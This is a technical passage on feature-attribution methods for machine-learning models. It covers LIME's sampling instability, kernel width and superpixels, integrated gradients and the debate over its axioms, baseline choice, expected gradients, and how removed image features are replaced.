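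In another experiment, workers marked words for deletion and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. Ten people did the first round, five more people then cleaned each resulting classifier, and a third round produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy rose on the web pages, which no worker had seen. The three rounds leading to each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of work on average and removed about 200 words when SP-LIME chose the documents.

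The best-known experiment used a deliberately bad classifier of huskies and wolves. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did, so the classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course looked at ten of its predictions, including one husky on snow labelled "wolf" and one wolf without snow labelled "husky". They then saw the same ten predictions with LIME's explanations.

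| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the same students answered both times, and no comparison group looked at the pictures again without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow anyway. The flaw was also simple and visible because one region of the picture determined the answer. An interaction like the one in "not bad film" would be much harder to spot from highlighted regions.

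### Different runs, different explanations

Because LIME samples its masks at random, running it twice on the same prediction can give two different lists of features. Ribeiro and colleagues called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it gives distant samples little weight. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* by running LIME 100 times on each of several inputs.

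The clearest case used artificial data with eight features. A small decision tree divided the data into six groups, and within each group the label depended on only three of the features. LIME was used to explain a random forest trained on this data, selecting the top three features for one point from each group. Different runs selected different features. In several groups LIME also favoured the features that divided the data over those that determined the label within the group, so more runs would not have led to the right answer.

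LIME gave stable results for other inputs. For one newsgroup post about cryptography, it selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time. It was also consistent for a random forest trained to imitate the risk scores of COMPAS, a commercial system that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In 50 runs on each of two defendants, the same five features kept appearing, including race and age. Zhang, Song and colleagues, who had no access to COMPAS itself, took this as a sign that COMPAS probably uses demographic features and deserves further investigation. But the stability is evidence only about the forest, which could rely on race as a substitute for information that COMPAS had and the forest lacked.

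Researchers have proposed several ways to measure the problem. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) uses two indices from earlier work, which measure whether repeated runs select the same features and whether they give those features the same weights. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) compared how reliably four methods rank features, on several data sets and kinds of model. SHAP's rankings were generally more stable than LIME's. LIME did better than random scores and DiCE, a method that searches for altered inputs that change the prediction. The comparison was meant to demonstrate the paper's measure, not to establish which method is best.

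More samples reduce the noise, and Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the weights settle on fixed values as the number of samples grows. Their theory gives little help in deciding how many samples are enough, though. The number they prove sufficient contains the factor d⁷ × exp(4/ν²), where d is the number of superpixels and ν the kernel width. At the image software's default width of 0.25, the exponential part alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. A similar bound in *GLIME* (2023) grows more than sixteenfold with each extra feature. Both bounds guarantee stability, but fewer samples can be enough. In Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments on simple models, 1,000 samples already gave weights close to the predicted ones.

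Goldwasser and Hooker offer a more practical reply by testing whether a particular ranking is stable. Suppose LIME ranks "superb" just above "brilliant". The regression can provide a standard error for each estimated weight. The test calculates how likely so large a lead would be if the true weight of "brilliant" were at least as high as that of "superb", given that "superb" came out ahead. To verify a set of the top K features, the analyst compares each feature in the set with each feature outside it, and accepts the set if every comparison has a p-value of at most α. The chance of wrongly accepting a set is then at most α.

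An analyst can't keep adding samples until this test succeeds, because each repeat of the test adds another chance of a false success. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore replace it with a sequential test, which remains valid however often the analyst checks the results. The theory assumes that the scores are independent and normally distributed. Scores from one regression can be mildly correlated, but in their experiments the tests remained valid and were somewhat conservative.

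A ranking that passes the test matches what LIME would produce with unlimited samples at the same settings, but those settings may still be wrong. With equal weights, "bad" and "film" both have a true weight of zero, so which word ranks second is arbitrary however many samples LIME draws, whereas "bad" definitely ranks second with the factor of 0.25.

### Kernel width and tables

In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg tested how the kernel width affects LIME for tables, using a function simple enough to check by hand, f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further columns that the function ignores. At a width of 1, LIME gave x₁ and x₂ weights with the correct signs and gave the other eight columns weights near zero. But the weights for x₁ and x₂ were about 11.4 and −4.1, even though the two columns matter equally to f. At a width of 0.53, the weight for x₂ vanished.

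The cause is how LIME treats numeric columns. The software divides each column into ranges, by default four that each contain a quarter of the data. For every sample, it picks a range at random in each column and draws a value from it. The mask records 1 if that range contains the original value and 0 otherwise. For a linear function, a column's weight then depends on the difference between the average value inside the original range and the average outside it. If the original range is symmetric around the centre of the weighted samples, the higher and lower values outside it cancel out and the two averages are equal. The column then gets a weight of zero, however much the function depends on it. Changing the kernel width moves that centre, so a column can drop out of the explanation at one width and return at another.

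*Explaining the Explainer* measured closeness between the actual values, whereas the software counts how many columns have moved to another range. *Looking Deeper* covers the default version. It shows that LIME gives columns the model ignores a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise, and that for linear models LIME's weights are proportional to the coefficients. For models built from decision trees, however, LIME can produce misleading artefacts. Garreau and von Luxburg also prove that the explanation depends only on the ranges that contain the input's values. The second loan model from earlier gives an applicant a score of 0.90 at an income of 55,000 and 0.70 at 65,000. If both incomes lie in the same quarter of the data, LIME gives both applicants the same explanation. An applicant whose income lies just across a boundary may get a completely different one.

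In a table, a column therefore counts as absent when its value has moved to another range. A column marked present still gets a new value from its original range, so a sample with every column marked present usually differs from the original record. This breaks the first of Covert and colleagues' conditions for f(S). The software also draws each column independently, which can produce combinations that no real record contains, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

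A good width is hard to choose. If it is too large, the surrogate is fitted over too wide an area. If it is too small, only samples with every column in its original range carry meaningful weight, and the surrogate becomes a constant. Garreau and von Luxburg found no principled way to choose a value in between. Zhang, Song and colleagues recommend adjusting how far from the input LIME samples. For one point in their artificial data, cutting that distance to a tenth let LIME recover the three features they already knew mattered locally. With a real model, an analyst can try several settings and report whether the ranking changes, but agreement between settings doesn't show which features the model uses.

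### Superpixels and images

For images, the closeness weight does little to make the fit local. The software keeps or removes each superpixel with equal probability, so if an image has 100 superpixels, more than 95% of the masks remove between 40 and 60 of them. The default formula only modestly favors the closer samples, with a weight of 0.67 when 40 superpixels are removed and 0.34 when 60 are. Hardly any of the 1,000 samples resemble the original photograph, so the fitted coefficients mostly describe how the model treats images with about half their superpixels removed. The procedure in the original paper chooses the number of features to keep at random, so it would also produce some nearly complete images.

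Garreau and Mardaoui show that when the kernel is very wide, a superpixel's weight is twice the difference between the model's average output when that superpixel is present and its average output over all masks. This is equivalent to the equal-weight calculation for "not bad film". They apply this formula to a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise, replacing removed superpixels with black. If the whole shape lies within one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0, as one would hope. If the shape spans p superpixels, each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1).

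The same shape gets a total weight of 1 when it falls in one or two superpixels, 0.75 when it falls in three, and about 0.31 when it falls in five. Shapley values would add to 1 in every case. A superpixel that contains a single pixel of the shape also gets the same weight as one that contains nearly all of it, because the detector fails if either is removed. The sizes of LIME weights are therefore a poor basis for comparing two images or two segmentations of the same image.

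By default, the software replaces each superpixel with its mean colour, which causes a related problem because the segmentation algorithm groups similar pixels. For a linear model, a superpixel's weight is the sum, over its pixels, of the model's coefficient times the difference between the pixel and its replacement. A patch of plain blue sky hardly changes when replaced with its mean colour, so LIME gives it a weight near zero even if the model depends heavily on blue sky.

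*LIMEcraft* (2021) also criticizes automatic superpixels because they can cut across partly hidden objects, and because image noise can change their sizes and so the areas that LIME highlights. It also reports that, on medical images, LIME favors sharp boundaries between superpixels. LIMEcraft lets the user outline a region of interest, such as a skin lesion, before an algorithm divides the image further. This gives the features a clear meaning and lets a specialist ask about the lesion directly. However, the explanation then depends on what the user thought to outline, and the model may rely on something the user never considered. The square patches in Jain and colleagues' version depend on neither a segmentation algorithm nor the user's expectations, but they ignore the outlines of objects.

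Some model behaviour cannot be explained by any division of an image into regions. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no list of present and absent superpixels can explain the prediction.

Garreau and Mardaoui also found a connection between LIME and integrated gradients, a method that doesn't use random masks. Between the original image and its replacement, a smooth model can be approximated by a linear function whose slopes are the model's average gradients along the straight line between the two. For this approximation, their formula for linear models gives each superpixel the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. They compared the top five superpixels from the two methods on 1,000 images per model, dividing the number of superpixels in both lists by the number in either. For small networks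 on the CIFAR-10 collection of tiny images, this overlap ranged from 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer down to 0.71 for one with twelve layers. For three large networks on ordinary photographs, it was between 0.35 and 0.43, against about 0.05 for a random selection. Integrated gradients needed 20 gradient calculations per image, and LIME needed 1,000 runs of the model. The connection doesn't hold for a random forest, whose output changes only in jumps. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so integrated gradients would give every superpixel a score of zero, while LIME can still detect the jumps.

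## How integrated gradients moves from an empty input to the real one

Integrated gradients scores features with gradients, but it doesn't rely on the gradient at the input alone, which can be zero even for a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method and gave a one-feature example of the problem:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

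ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, so its gradient at x = 2 is 0. An attribution based on that gradient gives x no credit, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Image networks show the same pattern. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels and colleagues faded photographs in from black and recorded the network's output for the correct class. The output rose while the pictures were still dim and then levelled off, an effect called saturation. At full brightness, the gradients were little help in explaining how the network had reached its answer. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a similar objection to LIME, because its ablated inputs may lie in the region where the output is flat.

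### The formula and the completeness check

Integrated gradients starts from a baseline x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. The score of feature i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

Here α is the fraction of the line covered so far, and the integral is the average gradient for feature i along the line. The score is the distance the feature moves times its average gradient. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the average is 0.5. The distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1, which equals the total rise in the output.

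In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × sum over k = 1, …, m of ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i.

With five steps, the points in the example are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Two of the five have a gradient of 1, so the score is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. With 25 steps, it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000 because it was highly non-linear.

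The user can tell whether m is large enough from the completeness property, which for integrated gradients reads

sum of IG_i over all features = f(x) − f(x′).

Over each short step along the line, the output changes by the sum of every feature's gradient times the distance that feature moves. Adding up these changes gives the total difference between the outputs on the baseline and the input, so the scores should sum to that difference. To check this, a user runs the model on both, compares the difference with the sum of the scores, and increases m, the number of steps, if they don't match. In the example, five steps give 0.8 instead of 1, so five is too few.

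This check catches little besides numerical error. Completeness holds for any baseline, even a badly chosen one, and an overestimate for one pixel can cancel an underestimate for another. Completeness also needs a condition that the original proof left out. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that the model must have gradients at almost every point on the line itself, and that its output must never change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The function max(x₁, x₂) fails this condition on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because it has a kink, and so no gradient, wherever x₁ = x₂.

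### Removal without removing any single feature

Comparing the two ends of the line is a removal experiment. In the earlier notation, f(x) is f(all) and f(x′) is f(none), and the scores add up to the difference between them. In between, though, all the features fade in together. Halfway from a black image to the photograph of the dog and its owner, every pixel has half its brightness. The method therefore never runs the model on an image with only the dog or only the owner.

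Integrated gradients can therefore give different scores from removing one feature at a time. For example, if f = x₁ · x₂, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), the gradient for x₁ is x₂, which rises from 0 to 1 along the line from baseline to input and averages 1/2. Each feature gets a score of 1/2, which is also its Shapley value. Removing either feature alone gives it a score of 1, as in the "and" model.

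Integrated gradients and the Shapley value assign credit differently for min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), an example from Sundararajan and colleagues. Along the line from (0, 0) to that input, x₁ is the smaller of the two, so only x₁ has a non-zero gradient and integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, add the example x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂, where integrated gradients divides the credit in proportion to the exponents.

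| Function and input (baseline 0, 0) | Single removal | Shapley value | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 0 |
| x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂ at (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 100/101 and 1/101 |

In the middle row, x₂ scores zero even though setting it to 0 would reduce the output to 0. This is because integrated gradients adds up only the effects of small changes, and small changes to x₂ have no effect anywhere on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer over the other. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the proportional split of x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂ fair and the equal split naive. But for someone who wants to know what would happen without a feature, the equal split is closer to the truth in both rows, since removing either feature reduces the output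 to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explain interactions between features.

Integrated gradients is fast because it fades in all the pixels together. The Shapley value instead adds them one at a time, in every possible order. A picture of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000! orders, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the model. Sundararajan and colleagues also suspected that pictures with some pixels real and others black could be unlike anything in the training data. Sturmfels and colleagues note that half-faded photographs have the same problem.

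### The axioms and the claim of uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues defended their method with axioms, formal properties that an attribution ought to have. Linearity, completeness and the dummy property have the same meaning as for the Shapley value, except that a baseline takes the place of the empty set. The other axioms are:

- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. The plain gradient fails this in the opening example.
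- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however their layers are built.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

Implementation invariance rules out DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass the output score backwards through the network layer by layer. Sundararajan and colleagues compared the networks

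ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)),

which always produce the same output. At the input (3, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 in both networks. Each of the other two methods gives different scores for the two networks. A developer using them could mistake an accident of construction for a difference in behaviour.

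The uniqueness claim is about path methods, which add up gradients along any route from the baseline to the input. The scores can depend on the route. For x₁ · x₂, Lerma and Lucas show that the score of x₁ is the area under the route, drawn in a unit square, and the score of x₂ is the area above it. A straight line cuts the square in half, so the two features get equal scores. A route that raises x₁ to 1 before changing x₂ has no area under it, so x₂ gets the whole score, and the reverse order gives the whole score to x₁. The Shapley value is the average score over all routes that change one feature at a time.

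Sundararajan and colleagues argued in two steps, both of which turned out to be false as stated. They first claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the dummy property, and then that integrated gradients is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry. They accepted that averages over several paths, including the Shapley value, meet the same axioms.

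Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, refuted the claim about path methods in general. The claim relied on a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a project, where costs never fall as demand rises and nobody pays a negative share. That theorem covers only paths that never backtrack, and averages of such paths. A neural network's output can fall as well as rise, so negative scores must be allowed, which also allows paths that backtrack. Suppose a path starts at (0, 0), goes once around the edge of the unit square, along the bottom first, and then follows the bottom and right edges to (1, 1). For x₁ · x₂, this path gives x₁ a score of −1 and x₂ a score of 2. These scores satisfy completeness, but no average of non-backtracking paths could give x₁ a negative score, because raising x₁ never lowers the output. Lundstrom and colleagues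 leave open whether a method that isn't built from paths could satisfy the four axioms.

Lerma and Lucas refuted the claim about symmetry. The axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. A method can follow the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others without violating the axiom. Lerma and Lucas call their own curve artificial and see no reason to use it, but a practical method can also leave the straight line and preserve symmetry. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) includes a proof that its method, which chooses a path according to the model's gradients, does so.

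Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the argument by adding requirements. Non-decreasing positivity forbids negative scores if the output never falls as any feature moves from its baseline value towards its input value. Together with completeness, linearity and the dummy property, it leaves only non-backtracking path methods and their averages. Affine scale invariance means that a change of units, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, doesn't change the scores. It forces the route to keep the same shape for every input, which closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. The paper gives four sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies:

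| Methods considered | Conditions |
|---|---|
| a single path that never backtracks | symmetry and affine scale invariance |
| any attribution with a baseline | linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality |
| any attribution with a baseline, for smooth models | linearity, completeness, dummy and symmetric monotonicity |
| any attribution with a baseline, for smooth models | credit for products of powers divided by exponent, and continuity under polynomial approximation |

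Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one feature's gradient is never larger than another's, its score per unit of movement isn't larger either. A version of this condition that doesn't use derivatives extends the result to networks with ReLU.

Proportionality applies when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Each feature must then receive credit in proportion to its value. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), integrated gradients divides the output of 64 into 16 and 48, while the Shapley value gives 19 and 45. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more natural for investors sharing a return than for the features of a model, and they doubt that any single attribution method is best. The repaired theorems show which properties a user accepts by choosing integrated gradients, but not whether a particular debugging question calls for those properties.

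The axioms also allow unstable scores. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that in networks with ReLU or max functions, a tiny change in the input can change the attribution disproportionately. For example, with the function min(x₁, x₂), x₁ gets all the credit at (1, 1.01) and x₂ gets all of it at (1.01, 1), although the output is 1 both times.

### A feature that equals its baseline value scores zero

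The factor (x_i − x′_i) in the formula is zero whenever a feature has the same value in the input as in the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore get zero attribution, even if the network recognises a blackbird by its colour. Sturmfels and colleagues showed this on Inception V4, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. With a black baseline, the attribution for a killer whale left out the black parts of the animal. When they changed the baseline to another colour, the attribution left out pixels of that colour instead.

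They also give a medical example, in which a model predicts a patient's risk and one feature is blood sugar. A patient with a blood sugar of 0 would be in mortal danger, yet a baseline of all zeros gives that feature a score of exactly 0. For other patients, the same baseline compares their blood sugar with a fatal value, which is a strange way to represent missing information.

Moving the baseline can also shift credit between features, even when the model, the input and the difference between the outputs at the baseline and the input stay the same. For x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gave 1/2 to each feature. With the baseline (1, 0), x₁ doesn't change, so it gets 0. The gradient for x₂ is x₁, which equals 1 all along the line, so x₂ gets 1.

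Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores describe the input's own output. Both (0, 0) and (1, 0) meet this condition. Partly for this reason, they add that the baseline should carry no signal. They warn that someone could alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" falls to zero. An attribution measured from that picture could reflect the altered baseline as much as the input.

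*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates each score into its two factors, the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradients. This helps explain a score of zero. If the distance is zero, the feature has the same value in the input and the baseline, and another baseline may give it a nonzero score. If the accumulated gradients are zero, either the output didn't respond to small changes in the feature along the line, or positive and negative responses cancelled.

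Sturmfels and colleagues tried four replacements for a single colour, and each has a weakness of its own:

| Baseline | Weakness |
|---|---|
| the valid image farthest from the input in pixel values | it contains a great deal of information about the input, so it doesn't represent absence |
| a blurred copy of the input | it favours fine detail, because pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change |
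| uniform random noise | some pixels match the input by chance and score near zero |
| the input plus Gaussian noise | some pixels match by chance here too, and the user has to choose the amount of noise |

In *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) argue that black images and noise images are both extreme outliers for a network trained on photographs, and that there may be no fixed baseline that suits every input while staying close to the data. Their alternative, SmoothTaylor, replaces the fixed baseline with random points drawn around the input. It multiplies the gradient at each point by the feature's distance from that point, then averages the results. They report that the resulting maps were less noisy and did better in a test that covered the highest-scoring regions and measured how far the output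 fell. However, the random points have to lie far enough from the input. In the opening example, the gradient is zero at every point close to x = 2, so the original problem returns if all the points are drawn there.

### Expected gradients averages over many baselines

If any single baseline hides something, an analyst can use many and average the results. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, call this expected gradients and draw the baselines from the training data:

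EG_i = average over x′ and α of (x_i − x′_i) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i.

For each term, the software picks a random training example x′ and a random fraction α, and calculates one gradient. A modified form of completeness still holds, in which the scores add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over the baselines. If the baselines for x₁ · x₂ are (0, 0) and (1, 0), each half the time, x₁ gets the average of 1/2 and 0, which is 1/4, and x₂ gets the average of 1/2 and 1, which is 3/4.

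Expected gradients can give credit even to a black pixel, because most photographs have something lighter in that position. In digit images altered so that the top left corner encoded the answer, the method correctly marked that corner. A simple edge detector produced a much more convincing picture of the digit, but its output had nothing to do with how the network worked.

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on artificial data with correlated features, using 18 measures of how well an attribution finds the important features. Expected gradients scored higher on 17, but the margins were small, such as 3.731 against 3.667 on a measure where the plain gradient scored 0.096. The reported p-value of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ is based on the number of wins and assumes that the 18 comparisons are independent. They share the same data, so the p-value overstates the evidence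 for a real advantage. The evidence that both methods outperform the plain gradient is much more convincing.

Averaging has drawbacks. Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients needs more samples than integrated gradients before its scores satisfy completeness, and they note that the analyst still has to choose a distribution of baselines. They compared all these options and did not find a best one. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often overstates the importance of irrelevant background.

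Goh and colleagues tested averages over random noise instead of training images, on 1,000 photographs. They covered the highest-scoring regions and measured the area under the curve of the network's output as it fell, where lower is better. For one network, the black baseline scored 23.6, a single noise baseline scored 21.5, and an average over five noise baselines also scored 21.5, so averaging added nothing on this measure. The noise baselines may have done better than black partly because the test also used random noise to cover the regions.

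### Newer baselines and paths

Several recent papers choose the baseline to fit a specific comparison. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) studies tissue slides, which the model receives as sets of vectors, each describing a small patch. A vector of zeros may have an unintended meaning, and the average patch is skewed towards the more common class. For slides with a tumour, the paper therefore draws the baseline from slides without one. The scores then show only what makes the model's output for the slide differ from its output for healthy tissue.

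*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) regards an explicit baseline as an advantage because it defines the question the analyst is asking. The paper tests attribution methods on the Lorenz-63 system, a small set of chaotic equations. Weather-like systems have no obvious empty state. Depending on the question, the baseline could be the average for that day of the year, a reference forecast, or another run of the same forecast. The overall average is riskier because it may be a state that never occurs.

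Two other papers from 2026 change what the baseline is. *FRInGe* sets the reference point in the space of the model's predictions, so the user doesn't have to pick a reference input by rule of thumb. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* averages the model's output over a distribution of inputs and tracks how that average changes as the distribution gradually reveals more about each feature. This method comes closer to representing missing information than a black pixel does, though the result still depends on the distribution.

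Researchers have also replaced the straight line with other paths. One reason is that a deep network's gradients fluctuate sharply along the line, and this noise can give irrelevant pixels large scores. *Guided Integrated Gradients* reveals the least important pixels first, whereas the straight line brightens all pixels at the same rate. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) surveys several more. One gradually sharpens a blurred image, another follows steep gradients to avoid the saturated region, and a third group uses a generative model to keep the intermediate images realistic. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) defines distance by the explained model's gradients and takes the shortest path. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains that two points in a graph, such as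 a network of linked documents, have no straight line between them and can have several shortest paths.

If the path depends on the model, the scores for the sum of two models need not equal the sum of their scores, because each model may have its own path. Completeness, the property that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), is very easy to satisfy. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a general scheme in which a rule divides the change in output at each step along the path among the features, in shares that add up to 1. Integrated gradients corresponds roughly to shares proportional to the gradients, and a variant called IDGI to shares proportional to their squares. If the output rises by 0.1 in a step where two features have gradients of 3 and 1, the first rule gives them 0.075 and 0.025, and the second gives them 0.09 and 0.01. Completeness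 is weak evidence that an attribution is right, because any rule of this kind satisfies it, even one that ignores the model and gives every feature an equal share.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) keeps the straight line but draws baselines at random from it. The paper proves that averaging over these baselines is the same as weighting the gradients on the original line. If every point is equally likely to be the baseline, the weight of a gradient is α, so gradients near the real input count most. The analysis shows that random noise in the gradients then causes a third as much variance in the scores as in ordinary integrated gradients. But the scores also shrink. For a linear model they are half as large, so the noise is about 15% greater relative to them. The weighting also favours the region where saturated networks have the smallest gradients,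 so in the opening example x would score 0.25 instead of 1.

### Two faults found in real models

One model that Sundararajan and colleagues examined was a network that predicted whether a molecule would act on a particular target, such as a protein. Its features described single atoms and pairs of atoms, and the baseline set all of them to zero. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores even though they were bonded to different neighbours, which a chemist would expect to matter. The researchers found that the architecture didn't fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs, so all atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically, whatever they were attached to.

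The useful clue was that several atoms had exactly equal scores, which would have been an unlikely coincidence if the network had used their neighbours. The size of the scores hardly mattered. The researchers confirmed the fault by inspecting the architecture rather than relying on the attributions alone.

They also studied a network that read questions about tables and predicted the type of answer, such as a number, a date or a yes or no. For the baseline, they set the numbers representing each word to zero. Most of the high-scoring words made sense. "How many" counted as evidence for a numerical answer, and so did "total number", which the researchers suggested as a new rule for hand-written question systems. But in a question about whether the basketball player Charles Oakley had played more minutes than Robert Parish, "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no answer, which Sundararajan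 and colleagues call an undesirable correlation.

A first name shouldn't determine whether a question has a yes-or-no answer, so the score gives a developer good reason to investigate. But the score alone doesn't show that the prediction depends on the name, because the question also begins with "did", which might be enough to produce the same prediction. The developer could check this by replacing "charles" with other first names and running the network again.

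## What to put in place of a removed feature

Replacing "charles" with another first name tests whether the network relies on that particular name, while replacing it with a blank tests whether the network relies on having a name there at all. A model's prediction can change with one replacement but not the other, so the result of a removal experiment depends on what the analyst puts in the removed feature's place.

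Most models can't run with a feature left blank. A convolutional network calculates its internal values as weighted sums of neighbouring pixels, and a sum has no value if one of its terms is missing. Skipping the missing pixel is the same as setting it to zero, which represents either black or the average colour, depending on how the software prepares the images. Similarly, a decision tree can't be followed past a split on whether income is above 50,000 if the income is missing.

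There are ways around this. In the table of existing methods that Covert and colleagues compiled, five methods train separate models on different sets of features, and another, INVASE, introduces missing features during training. A model retrained without a feature is a different model, though, and it may have learned to get the same information from somewhere else. Some transformers accept images with patches left out. For everything else, the analyst builds

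ablated input = mask × original + (1 − mask) × replacement

and has to choose the last term.

### Six kinds of replacement

| Replacement | What fills the gap | What the analyst assumes |
|---|---|---|
| fixed value | black, white, grey, or the average of the data | the model treats this value as no evidence |
| blur | a weighted average of the pixels around each point, including the removed ones | only fine detail matters |
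| noise | random values | the model treats random texture as no evidence |
| marginal draw | the feature's value in a randomly chosen example | the model behaves sensibly on combinations that may never occur |
| conditional draw | a value that is plausible given the features that remain | somebody can estimate which values are plausible |
| generative in-filling | content painted in by a network trained to complete images | the painted content is realistic and shows what could have been there |

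Noise and the two kinds of draw give a different ablated input each time, so the analyst averages the output over many draws.

Analysts often choose the fixed value by convention. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of tests for attribution methods, uses zero because people usually consider it neutral. *Best of both worlds* (2021) lists black, white, noise, the average image and the median image as possible "uninformative" baselines, but calls the idea of an uninformative baseline fuzzy and mostly reports results for white. Whether a value is informative depends on the model and the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that black pixels are themselves features. The problem is easier to see in tabular data. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn et al., 2021) gives the example of a column that codes four categories as 0 to 3. If 0 means "self-employed", a baseline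 of zero compares every applicant with a self-employed one.

Noise can also leave some of the feature's original information in place. One common version adds random values to the original instead of overwriting it, so a bright pixel usually stays fairly bright.

### Removing a bird from a photograph

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, tested four replacements for removed features. They used a segmentation network to find the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, filled the bird's area in each of the four ways, and ran a classifier on the results. It seems obvious that the classifier should rarely name the species once the bird is gone.

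| Filling | Photographs still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| original bird | 92.3% |
| blur | 26.4% |
| grey | 13.3% |
| inpainted background | 8.9% |
| noise | 4.4% |

Blur fails to remove the bird because it keeps the bird's main colours and overall shape, which were enough for the classifier to identify it in about a quarter of the photographs. Blurring the whole image can also fail. When Agarwal and Nguyen did this to 2,000 images, the average probability of the correct class was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 for guessing among 1,000 classes.

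Grey does better, but it leaves a bird-shaped patch on the branch, which is still evidence of a bird. Noise also leaves the outline visible. Agarwal and Nguyen say that blurred and grey photographs are three times as recognisable as inpainted ones, but their figures support this only for blur, and the ratio for grey is about 1.5.

Noise gives the lowest accuracy, but this doesn't show that it is the best replacement. The model may get some answers right from the background, since a pond is real evidence for a duck, and a good replacement should preserve that evidence. Noise could also have lowered accuracy by adding a distracting texture, so the result may reflect the noise as well as the missing bird.

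A patch can change a classifier's output even when it covers only background. Agarwal and Nguyen slid a grey square across 1,000 photographs and looked only at positions outside the box around the object. The probability of the correct class changed by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 when an inpainter filled the same square. In one photograph, greying out parts of the background lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.003, even though the car was still visible. They also found that the classifier labelled about a fifth of 100,000 grey-patched images generated by LIME as jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood, a frilly grey mushroom.

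A marginal draw would fill the bird's area with the pixels at the same positions in another photograph. This would remove the bird's colours but leave a bird-shaped piece of a kitchen or a street, so the outline would again remain.

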